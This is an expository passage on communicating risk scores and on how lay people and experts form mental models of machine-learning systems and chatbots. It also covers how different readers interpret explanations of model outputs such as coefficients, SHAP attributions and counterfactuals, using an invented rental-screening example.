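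Counts are not easier for every question, though. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* looks at how people judge the probability that two things are both true, such as having cancer and testing positive. Fenwick and colleagues report that people did better with probabilities than with natural frequencies in three of the five ways of presenting the information. In those three, people given probabilities saw the one they needed directly, while people given frequencies had to find two counts and combine them.

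Fenwick and colleagues propose a broader explanation, in which people learn several methods and choose among them based on the problem and their experience. In a study of South Korean medical students, about 86% of answers were correct after training with either natural frequencies or the formula. Students new to the topic benefited more from natural frequencies, but those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. This would explain why an expert may find a percentage clear and not realize that a lay person needs the counts.

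### What a risk score can mean for one person

A woman who understands that 8 of 103 women with positive tests (7.8%) have cancer may still ask what this means for her. On one of the two main views of probability, the figure describes only the group, and she either has cancer or does not. On the other, it measures how confident she should be that she has cancer if she knows nothing else relevant. On both views, the figure depends on which group we put her in.

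Suppose she was tested because she had found a lump, and that 10% of women with such a lump have cancer. Of 1,000 women like her, 100 would have cancer. If the test works equally well for this group, 80 of those 100 would test positive, and so would about 86 of the other 900. Her probability of cancer would then be 80 out of 166, or about 48%, although her test result is the same as before. So a patient who objects that a statistic doesn't apply to her may be right, if she knows something about herself that the statistic leaves out.

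*Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review of how to tell patients about their risk of broken bones, recommends wording such as "X out of 100 people like you". The "people like you" are the reference group, the people whose outcomes the figure describes. But the wording doesn't specify how they are like the patient, and everyone belongs to many groups. The invented figures below are for four groups of women aged 70, and the patient belongs to all of them.

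| Reference group | Number of women | Broke a bone within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All women aged 70 | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) |
| Those who take a certain drug | 2,000 | 400 (20%) |
| Those who exercise every day | 2,000 | 100 (5%) |
| Those who do both | 40 | 4 (10%) |

A doctor could correctly tell this patient that her risk is 20%, based on women who take the drug, or 5%, based on women who exercise. Two risk scores could differ in the same way if one were based only on the drug and the other only on exercise. Both could still be accurate, in the sense that 20 of every 100 women with her score on the first break a bone, and 5 of every 100 with her score on the second do.

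The women who both take the drug and exercise match the patient most closely, but by the law of large numbers, rates from small groups are less reliable. With only 4 broken bones among 40 women, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. Matching her weight, diet and family history as well would make the group more like her, but might leave nobody to count.

Most risk scores use too many facts for people to be counted in this way. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) extended research on natural frequencies from a single test to several pieces of evidence. As Fenwick and colleagues note, they acknowledged that 20 pieces would require a tree with more than 2 million counts. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, just over a million, and each combination has to be divided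 into people who have the outcome and people who don't. Most of these groups would be empty in any real set of records. A score based on so many facts usually comes from a formula fitted to people who share some of them, so "people like you" may refer to a group that nobody has observed.

One person's outcome is also very weak evidence of whether their score was right. If a woman with a 20% risk breaks a bone, she may be one of the 20 in every 100 who were expected to. We can check the score only by following many people who received similar ones. The woman also cannot tell from her score what would happen if she changed her habits. The women who exercise every day may have been healthier to begin with, so taking up exercise might not lower her risk to their 5%.

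An honest explanation would include who the figure describes and what it leaves out. The doctor might tell this patient: "Of every 100 women your age who take this drug, about 20 break a bone within ten years. That figure doesn't account for your daily exercise." The patient would then know one reason her own risk may be different.

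## What do lay people think a machine-learning system is doing?

A formula that turns twenty facts about a patient into a risk score can be a simple machine-learning system. Nobody writes a rule for each kind of patient. Engineers choose the general form of the formula and let a training procedure set certain numbers in it, called parameters. The procedure compares the formula's outputs with outcomes that people have already recorded, and adjusts the parameters bit by bit to make the errors smaller. A spam filter, for example, might give each email a score:

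score = a × (number of times "free" appears) + b × (number of times "meeting" appears)

It then blocks emails with high scores. If most of the recorded emails with "free" in them were spam and most of those with "meeting" were not, training will make *a* positive and *b* negative, and no programmer has to know that "meeting" suggests an email isn't spam.

The language models behind chatbots have billions of parameters. Training first adjusts these parameters so that the model gives a high probability to the piece of text that comes next, and companies usually train the model further to produce answers that people rate highly. Nobody can predict how the model will respond to a new request just by reading its parameters. Most users know little of this but still form ideas about these systems.

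### Eight office workers and a colored screen

*How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) followed eight employees in a university's human resources department for six weeks. A screen outside each of their managers' offices used a scale from red to green to show whether the manager was free to talk. For three months before the study, software had prompted the managers every hour to report how interruptible they were. A training procedure then found which patterns of typing, sound, open computer windows and nearby wireless networks went with their answers.

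None of the employees knew anything about programming or machine learning. The researchers interviewed them once before the screens went up and four times afterward, and found four kinds of mental model.

| How the employee thought the screen worked | Employees |
|---|---|
| It follows simple rules, such as turning red if the manager is on the phone | 2 |
| The manager sets the color by hand | 1 |
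| It recognizes what the manager is doing and looks this up in a list of priorities | 2 |
| It compares the manager's activity with past levels | 3 |

The last of these was closest to the truth. The structure of an employee's model hardly changed over the weeks, whichever model they started with, although some people added a condition to cover a special case.

Their beliefs about what the system could sense did change. Over time they named fewer sensors, and a larger share of those they named were right. The average number of correct sensors they named barely changed, from 2.1 at the start to 2.0 at the end, so they had dropped wrong guesses without learning about additional sensors. Some of their reasons were poor. One employee rightly ruled out cameras, but only because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the screen had not changed after she talked with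 her manager in the office.

For half of the employees, the screen also listed up to three signals that had contributed most to the current color. The list made no measurable difference to their mental models. The employee who thought the manager set the color was in this group and took the list as the manager's justification. If the screen was red while the manager was free, this employee assumed the manager had forgotten to press the key.

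Eight people are too few to show how common any of these models is. The interviews may also have made the models look more stable than they were, because people asked to explain the same device every week may repeat their earlier answers. Several of the employees still had little confidence in their explanations at the end.

### What teenagers know about training

*Investigating Youths' Everyday Understanding of Machine Learning Applications* (Morales-Navarro and Kafai, 2024) applied diSessa's idea of knowledge in pieces to machine learning. Nineteen teenagers, aged 14 to 16, from a science center's out-of-school program took part in a two-hour workshop in 2022. Some had taken computing courses, but none had studied machine learning. In small groups, they explored how several devices worked, including a voice assistant, a TikTok face filter, a baseball cap that lit up at the sound of cheering,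 and a plush bat that reacted when someone moved its wings.

Morales-Navarro and Kafai identified two pieces of knowledge in what the teenagers said and drew. The first was that applications learn from examples, and the second was that they recognize patterns in their input and respond differently to different patterns. The teenagers said almost nothing about how a system gets from examples to patterns. One mentioned "the neural network or whatever" without elaborating.

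Their explanations depended on the situation they had in mind. A boy named Jamar insisted that the cap contained a programmed example of a crowd cheering at a Phillies game. When another boy, Armando, asked about a game between other teams, Jamar said instead that "AI recognizes cheering and clapping based on the examples". The group came up with ideas about the face filter, which worked badly on some people, that they had not had about the other devices. Armando said that it lacked "the right training data", which is a good explanation of why a filter might fail on faces unlike those in its examples.

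These pieces are much larger than p-prims, the small intuitions that people use without noticing. When a teenager says that a cap learned from recordings of cheering, they are putting an idea into words, and they may have picked it up from the news or a computing class. While the groups worked, the researchers also displayed a question about the role of machine learning, which may have prompted some of the answers.

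The study also does not rule out that the teenagers held small theories, because the researchers mostly looked for themes across the groups and did not compare each teenager's explanations of different devices. Jamar changed his mind after a counterexample, as someone revising a theory might.

Other researchers describe users as having folk theories, which are informal and often incomplete explanations of why a system behaves as it does. For example, some social media users believe that their feed shows whatever the company wants them to see. Morales-Navarro and Kafai contrast their approach with studies that treat such explanations as coherent. But research on folk theories has also found that people hold several competing theories of one feed, so the two approaches differ less than their names suggest.

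The office workers' stable models are more like a theory than Jamar's answers are. But the office workers kept explaining one device in one place, while the teenagers had to explain several devices, some of which failed in front of them. diSessa would expect more varied answers from the teenagers even if both groups had the same kind of knowledge.

### Predicting an algorithm without knowing how it works

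In neither study did the researchers test how well people could predict what a system would do next. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, did so with 1,250 American adults. They argue that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Available:** the idea behind the algorithm comes easily to mind in that setting, as the number of likes does on social media.
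- **Compact:** people can think of what the algorithm does as a single idea. Several signals can count as one idea if people already group them, as they do with likes and replies under "engagement".
- **Aligned:** a person who applies the idea gets the same results as the algorithm.

The researchers made 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Five met all three conditions. The table shows some of the 25.

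| What the algorithm put first | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posts that a language model rated as most factual in style | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posts with the most first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Well-written or badly written posts, depending on how many likes they had | Yes | No | Yes |
| Posts with the most likes, but with some posts randomly moved | Yes | Yes | No |

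Each person studied one algorithm's feed for at least a minute, with no explanation of how the algorithm worked. They then guessed which post the algorithm would rank higher in each of ten pairs of new posts, and learned whether they were right. Finally, they judged 30 more pairs without feedback. Someone who guessed at random would get half of them right.

People's predictions were right 85% of the time on average for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time for the other 20. The lowest accuracy among the five was 79.6%, which was still higher than the highest among the other 20, 61.6%. Meeting only one or two of the conditions made no reliable difference.

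The complexity of the program mattered much less. People could predict a ranking of posts by how factual they sound, which the researchers produced with a large language model. They could not predict a ranking based on the number of commas, which a few lines of code can count, because hardly anyone thought of commas.

Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked. Only 133 of the 1,250 gave a description that closely or completely matched the real algorithm, and 125 of these were among the roughly 250 people whose algorithm met all three conditions. People whose description matched completely were right 97.5% of the time, so the hard part was finding the right idea rather than applying it.

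Many others predicted well with a wrong idea of how the algorithm worked. One woman put the post with fewer words first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm she was predicting used likes, retweets and views. This worked because the signals were correlated in these posts. For example, a ranking by writing quality agreed 85% of the time with a ranking that put the least abusive posts first. Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that someone has the right mental model.

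When people couldn't find the right idea, they often fell back on a familiar one. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought it used likes, replies or something similar. More than 50 people started with one idea and added more features after getting practice questions wrong. They seldom said how the features combined, so their explanations were hard to disprove but of little use for prediction. Some of the office workers had also adjusted their models instead of replacing them.

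### How far the result reaches

The experiment gives better evidence that the three conditions together are enough for good predictions than that all three are necessary. Alignment is necessary partly by definition, because not even an expert could fully predict an algorithm that moves posts at random. The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions.

In an earlier version of the study, people predicted one algorithm, based on the ratio of likes to views, better than they should have according to the theory. Popowski and colleagues attributed this to other signals that correlated with the ratio, and showed in a follow-up that people did worse on posts without these correlations. They then left that algorithm and two others out of the new experiment. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that people may often predict an algorithm that fails one of the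 theory's conditions, because ordinary posts have such correlations too.

The test was also easier than real life in one respect, because each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. Most of the algorithms were made up. Real feeds combine many signals and adjust to each user, so the theory implies that many will be hard to predict, but the experiment did not test this.

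Still, the result is strong evidence against the view that lay people cannot grasp complex algorithms. With a few minutes' experience and no explanation, participants could predict rankings that depended on a large neural network. Their understanding was abstract. They knew, in terms they already used, what result the algorithm was meant to produce, but they knew nothing about the steps that produced it.

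This kind of knowledge may be enough for someone browsing for entertainment, but it may not be for someone who writes about past self-harm to find others who are recovering. That person needs to know exactly which posts the algorithm treats as inappropriate. Popowski and colleagues point out that people often need to know something about a system's internal workings to recognize its mistakes.

### Database, person or word predictor?

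No single familiar idea covers everything a chatbot does. People commonly think of one as a database that looks up answers, a person who knows things, or a program that predicts the next piece of text. These views lead to different expectations when, for example, a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle.

| Mental model | Why the date is wrong | What will happen if I ask again? |
|---|---|---|
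| Database | Someone entered it wrongly | The same date will come back |
| Person | It misremembered, or lied | It may admit that it isn't sure |
| Word predictor | A wrong date fitted the sentence well | A different date may appear, just as confidently |

The third model is closest to how a language model produces text, but the first is sometimes partly right because many chatbots can now also search the web.

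In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) studied how Americans think of AI by asking people to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups, including "tool", "brain", "god" and "thief". Another group, "synthesizer", included comparisons to a chef combining ingredients. A language model works more like that than like a database.

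Human-like comparisons became 34% more common or stronger over the period, based on a measure of whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like on this measure, but someone who writes it may mean only that AI explains things well. Cheng and colleagues also told people that accuracy didn't matter, so the answers are better evidence of which comparisons come to mind than of what people would expect a chatbot to do.

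How companies and the media present chatbots can change what people believe about them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used videos that described language models as machines, tools or companions, and found that the companion videos affected which mental abilities people thought the models had. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that decades of science fiction have encouraged people to see AI as nearly human, and that ordinary conversation with a chatbot makes this even easier.

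Few studies compare lay people's models of chatbots with experts'. The closest is by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, which *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes. People who had a background in computer science or used such systems heavily treated a nonsensical reply from ChatGPT as an error and carried on, while novices thought ChatGPT had produced it of its own accord and found it uncanny or frightening.

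This suggests that novices applied a mental model of a person, while the others applied one of a machine. But the more experienced group included heavy users without technical training, so its members may simply have seen enough odd replies to stop worrying about them. Calling a reply an "error" also explains fairly little. A language model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, so someone who thinks of a false sentence as a malfunction may wrongly expect the rest of the reply to be accurate.

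### If it can do this, what else can it do?

People use whatever mental model they have of a chatbot to guess from one answer how well it will handle the next question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 kinds of test. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate.

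For most random pairs of questions, learning how a language model did on one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. They didn't think, for example, that knowing about a television comedy had any bearing on arithmetic. Failures affected their estimates more than successes. A statistical model fitted to the guesses predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. If a language model failed an easy question about color, for instance, people were likely to doubt it on chemistry, but a correct answer about color had little effect on their estimate.

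These guesses about what else a model can do would be reasonable if it were a person, but a language model can get a calculation in economics right and then fail at basic arithmetic. A more capable model can therefore serve people worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who sees each of them at work trusts the first with ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. The user trusts the second with ten questions of each of the three kinds and gets 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

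Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if they would rely on a model once they were at least 50% sure of it, but worst if they had to be 99% sure. The second result is weak because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Such guesses come from what Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for AI. They used 414 school mathematics problems, on which ChatGPT 3.5 scored 82% and people averaged 67%. Whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Yet participants expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for people, though this effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. Newer chatbots would solve nearly all of these problems, but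 the experiment measured people's expectations, which may not have changed as much.

In another experiment, people chose whether a human or an AI should do each of 60 tasks, and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, everyone had to choose who would do ten more tasks of each kind. The average number solved would be:

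- humans for the easy tasks and AI for the hard ones: 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4
- AI for everything: 6.6 + 6.6 = 13.2
- humans for everything: 7.8 + 2.3 = 10.1

When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of people chose it for everything. When the researchers called it a "black box" and removed the human touches, only 15% did, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55% to 73%. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, and choosing the AI for everything lost people only about one task in 20. Still, people made this mistake even after watching 60 results.

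People also judge AI by how human its mistakes are. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents useless answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. For example, a question about which car seat to buy might get an answer about where to install one, or an answer about baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person might make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw these more reasonable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the second group had judged it too harshly.

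A recent experiment found less evidence of projection. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, always either the simplest or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 for those who had seen it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

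Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care whether they can tell where a tool will fail, as well as whether it fails as a person would. In their experiment, both patterns were easy to spot. People don't distrust a calculator, for example, because it can multiply but can't talk. This explanation could plausibly reconcile the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing their data and haven't yet tested it.

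People also project human traits onto AI when they predict its choices and abilities. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's actual choices. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, and continue to expect this after seeing evidence against it. These studies suggest that many people generally use what they know about humans to predict how AI will behave, though they do so more readily for some pairs of tasks than for others.

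### Where experts have no working model either

Experts in machine learning know how training works, but this often doesn't let them work out what a particular trained system will do.

In the office study, Tullio and colleagues could not interpret some of the patterns that training had found in the managers' behavior because the patterns were too specific. For one manager, the full system was right 98.2% of the time, but the part they could explain in words was right only 86.5% of the time. They had built the system themselves, and it was tiny compared with a language model.

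Experts have trouble predicting even which tasks a language model will do well. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well language models estimate probabilities, such as the chance that something is true of a person, without special training for the task. Accuracy varied widely even among tasks that used the same dataset, so researchers who find that a model predicts one fact about people well have little reason to trust it on another.

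Human projection can mislead experts too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when researchers use a language model in place of human participants and its answers match people's on one task, they may expect the match to carry over to related tasks, as it would if the answers came from people. *Position* (2024), a paper about claims that AI has reached human-level intelligence, argues more generally that experts, like lay people, interpret a system whose workings they can't see by comparing it with themselves.

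Thinking of a chatbot as a word predictor is an accurate mental model, but it doesn't tell people whether the chatbot can do a given job. The expert's main advantage is knowing to test the chatbot on that job. The probabilities a model gives can also help with individual cases. On many of the tasks in the 2025 study, language models were more often right when they gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, even though the probabilities themselves were usually inaccurate. A hospital that had confirmed this pattern for its own task could let the model sort the cases with extreme probabilities and have a doctor look at the rest.

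## What do different readers take from the same explanation of a machine-learning output?

People usually have to guess why a machine-learning system produced a particular output, but sometimes a company or developer explains it. The same explanation may help a data scientist find a fault in the system but be useless to the person the system turned down. It may also leave either of them feeling they understand the output better than they do.

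### Four ways to explain one refusal

Suppose that a rental agency screens applicants with a small model, invented here, that gives each of them a score:

score = −1 + 0.8 × (years of rental history) − 0.5 × (missed payments)

Missed payments include those on loans and phone bills, so someone who has never rented may have some. A training procedure chose the three numbers to match decisions that the agency's staff had made in the past. The model then turns the score into a probability of approval:

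probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here e is about 2.718. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the agency refuses anyone below that. Ana has never rented a home and has missed one payment. Her score is −1 + 0 − 0.5 = −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18, so the agency refuses her.

The agency could show Ana the model's coefficients, −1, 0.8 and −0.5. These describe the model completely, and anyone who has both formulas can work out the result for any applicant. But Ana might think that 0.8 means 80%, or that every year of renting raises her probability by the same amount. In fact, a first year would raise it from 0.18 to 0.33, while a sixth would raise it only from 0.92 to 0.96.

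A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it moved the output. That change is measured against a comparison case, called the baseline, so every attribution depends on which baseline is used. The table shows attributions for Ana's score using two different baselines.

| | Compared with a typical applicant (3 years, no missed payments) | Compared with a first-time renter (0 years, no missed payments) |
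|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Effect of rental history | −2.4 | 0 |
| Effect of the missed payment | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ana's score | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Ana scored lower than a typical applicant mostly because she has no rental history, but she scored lower than another first-time renter entirely because of her missed payment. Both attributions are correct, but the comparison with the first-time renter could mislead her, because the agency would also refuse that renter, who has no missed payment.

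SHAP, a widely used attribution method, can express the effects as probabilities. As Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) explain in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, it uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among players. The typical applicant has a probability of 0.80. If we remove the rental history and then add the missed payment, the history accounts for a drop of 53.3 percentage points and the payment for 8.7. In the opposite order, the history accounts for 52.9 points and the payment for 9.1. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives 53.1 and 8.9, a total drop from 0.80 to 0.18. The order makes little difference in this model, but it can matter a great deal when inputs interact strongly, and the averages then hide the interaction.

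A counterfactual explanation would tell Ana what change in the inputs would have changed the result. With two years of rental history, her score would be −1 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and her probability 0.52, so the agency would approve her. This is easy to understand, but it describes only one of several routes to approval. Fifteen months of history and no missed payments would also just qualify her. The explanation also assumes that nothing else changes. If Ana missed one more payment during her two years of renting, her probability would be only 0.40. The agency might also be using a different model by then.

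Finally, the agency could explain in plain words what the result means: "You have no record of paying rent, so we consider you a risk." Broniatowski uses a similar rental application to argue that an applicant can act on such a statement without knowing any machine learning, by building a rental history. But the statement leaves out the missed payment and how much history would be enough. Ana may also be unable to build a history if every agency refuses people who have never rented.

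### What makes a tenant pay?

None of these explanations shows what causes people to pay their rent reliably. The model learned what the agency's staff had looked for, and the staff may have been wrong. Training it on tenants' payment records instead wouldn't show the cause either. People with steady incomes may rent for longer and pay on time, in which case two years of renting would raise Ana's score without making her more reliable. Or paying reliably may lead to longer rental histories, because landlords evict tenants who don't pay.

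A hospital project from the 1990s shows why the difference matters. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe how researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them. One of their models consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that asthma looked protective in the records.

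A counterfactual explanation of the pneumonia model's output could have accurately shown that a certain patient's predicted risk would be lower if he had asthma. A doctor who took this as a fact about pneumonia might have sent patients with asthma home. The readable rules helped because the researchers found the rule linking asthma to lower risk odd and looked for the reason outside the model. Someone who knew a lot about machine learning but nothing about asthma could have seen nothing wrong with the same rule.

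Broniatowski makes the same point about attribution methods. These methods show which inputs go with an output, and a person has to supply the cause. One of his examples uses LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's behavior around a single case. A classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf, and LIME marked the snow in the background as the reason. A developer who knows that training pictures of wolves often contain snow can see what to fix. But the explanation doesn't show whether the classifier would do better on pictures without snow. It also describes the simple model, which may not match the complex one away from that case.

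People who have to act on an output may be especially likely to read causes into it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given their reasons. The managers or doctors who receive it want to know what would happen if they changed one of the variables, which they can't learn from the list. This account describes how such projects tend to go, without measuring how often readers infer causes from the list.

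### How an output arose and what it means

Broniatowski concludes that people need both an explanation of how a machine-learning system produced an output and an interpretation that connects the output to what they want and have to decide. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. He bases this distinction on the one fuzzy-trace theory makes between gist and exact detail.

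In Ana's case, the coefficients are an explanation and the plain statement is an interpretation. Broniatowski thinks explanations suit developers, who have to find and fix faults, and interpretations suit people who have to decide what to do. If he is right, more detail about the mechanism won't necessarily help Ana and could make the meaning harder for her to find.

Paterakis and colleagues nearly reverse Broniatowski's usage, connecting interpretability with *how* a model reached a decision and explainability with *why*. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) says that interpretability generally comes from a match between a person's mental model of how a system will behave and what it actually does. By that standard, Ana's agency could test its explanations by asking applicants to predict the model's decisions. Because these definitions differ, a promise that a system is "interpretable"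 means little until we know which definition the speaker is using.

Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, ran an early test of whether people experience making sense of a system's results separately from seeing how it made its predictions. They analyzed ratings from 43 people, some of them data scientists and some experts in subjects such as botany, who had tried software that builds machine-learning models automatically. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of statements that people tend to rate alike, and found that statements about the two experiences fell into separate groups.

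That fits Broniatowski's distinction, but the evidence is weak. Forty-three people is a small sample for an analysis of 39 items, and one item, about being able to explain the reasoning behind the predictions, belonged to both groups. People who scored higher on tests of numeracy and careful thinking reported making better sense of the results. We don't know whether they were right, because the study asked people to rate their own understanding and didn't test it. The study shows that making sense of a result feels different from knowing how it arose, but it doesn't show that people can do one without the other.

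The distinction works best when Ana accepts the decision and wants to know what to do next, and less well if she wants to contest it. Suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. If the agency corrects the record, her score rises to −1 and her probability to 0.27, so it will still refuse her. She can work this out from the coefficients but not from the plain statement. Now suppose she rented abroad for three years and the agency failed to count them. Her score should be 0.9 and her probability 0.71. The words "no record of paying rent" are enough for her to spot this mistake, but only because they accurately report an input that the model used.

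Ana could also object to the rule itself, perhaps because it shuts out young people and recent immigrants. For that she would need to know how heavily the model weighs rental history. She would also need evidence of how other applicants fared, which no explanation of a single output contains.

The laws Broniatowski cites also provide for some explanation of how a model works. US credit rules require a lender that refuses an application to disclose its main reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. A recital in the European Union's data protection regulation mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision and a right to challenge it. Broniatowski also writes that applicants will want to know the standards a system applies to them, and a standard such as "two years of rental history" is part of how the model works.

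Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a computer system that rated a teacher very differently from one year to the next. The system relied only on students' test scores, and knowing this would have given the teacher and the school's administrators good reason to trust the ratings less. They did not need the formula, but a statement of what the rating meant for the teacher's job would not have helped them either. How much of the mechanism a person needs to understand depends on what they want to do. Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to understand more than someone who wants to comply with it, and a developer who has to repair the system needs to understand the most.

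### Data scientists who took the charts at face value

Broniatowski's advice assumes that people with technical training can use detailed explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found that many could not. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from 1994 US census records who earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant had one of two tools for explaining the model. One showed SHAP attributions. The other worked with models that add up a separate curve for each input, much as the agency's model adds up two straight lines.

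The researchers prepared six problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as people sometimes do when they fill in missing values with the average. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

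The data scientists identified an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. The data scientists rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because many other people used them. So an explanation meant to expose faults in the model sometimes helped people rationalize them.

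Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists with the same model and tools. Every chart had an axis showing a score, such as the SHAP attribution. For the charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6% of participants could say accurately what this score was, and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half didn't understand it at all, and many of them thought it was the model's prediction. A data scientist who made that mistake about Ana would think −2.4 was her result, when it is the effect of her rental history.

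The researchers showed about half of the participants charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable and about as willing to deploy the model.

People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. But one person with two months' experience worried about the jump in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in the rearranged charts. Participants who felt surer that they understood the charts also tended to read them better, though their confidence was still too high. Participants read the charts of separate curves more accurately than the SHAP charts, but the two tools differed in so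 many ways that we can't tell why.

Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, who both worked on this study, suggest that data scientists may have only a functional mental model of these tools, meaning they know how to use them but not how they work. Many drivers know their cars in the same way. This is a problem here because the data scientists were using the tools to decide whether a model was sound.

### The same numbers, read by people with and without training

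Kaur and colleagues studied only people who work with machine learning, but *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups watched robots that explained their actions in different ways, including in ordinary sentences and in bare numbers. Both trusted the numbers more than was justified, but for different reasons. People with a background in AI tended to think the numbers would help them diagnose the robot's behavior, even when they couldn't tell what the numbers meant. People without one tended to take the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

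The study measured what people thought of the explanations, so it can't show which group understood the robots better. But it makes it less likely that Kaur and colleagues' findings were only due to careless data scientists. A trained person knows that numbers like these can be useful, and may therefore assume a display of them is useful when it isn't. If the agency gave Ana her attributions to three decimal places, she might think the agency had assessed her very precisely, and a data scientist might assume someone had checked the numbers.

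A natural response is to use a model simple enough for everyone to see all of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), an experiment that Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe. Lay people recruited online used a model to help estimate apartments' sale prices. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any differences in what they did came from how the researchers presented the model.

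People who saw the coefficients of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it in one measurable sense. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than the others did, even though following it would have helped them. People who saw the coefficients were also worse at noticing and correcting for the model's large mistakes.

The researchers think this probably happened because the coefficients gave people too much to attend to. An employee at Ana's agency, busy checking that −1 + 0 − 0.5 makes −1.5, might likewise fail to ask whether "0 years" can be right for a woman of 45. The experiment shows that someone can know what a model will do without being able to tell whether its output is right. Judging the output requires knowing about apartments or tenants as well as about the model.

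### Felt understanding and measured understanding

A reader may say that an explanation was clear and still be unable to use it. To detect this, researchers have to ask people how well they understand a system and then test them. Chromik and colleagues did both in an experiment modeled on the original studies of the illusion of explanatory depth. Most of their participants had no practical knowledge of AI.

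Participants imagined lending money through a website that showed loan requests in a spreadsheet. For each request, a model predicted the risk that the borrower would miss a repayment. The baseline was 32%, the share of past loans that had gone wrong. Red cells marked facts about the borrower that raised the risk relative to the baseline, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could call up new sets of requests and try out borrowers of their own.

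Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. The table shows the average ratings for 40 people who took part on a video call with a researcher and 107 who took part alone.

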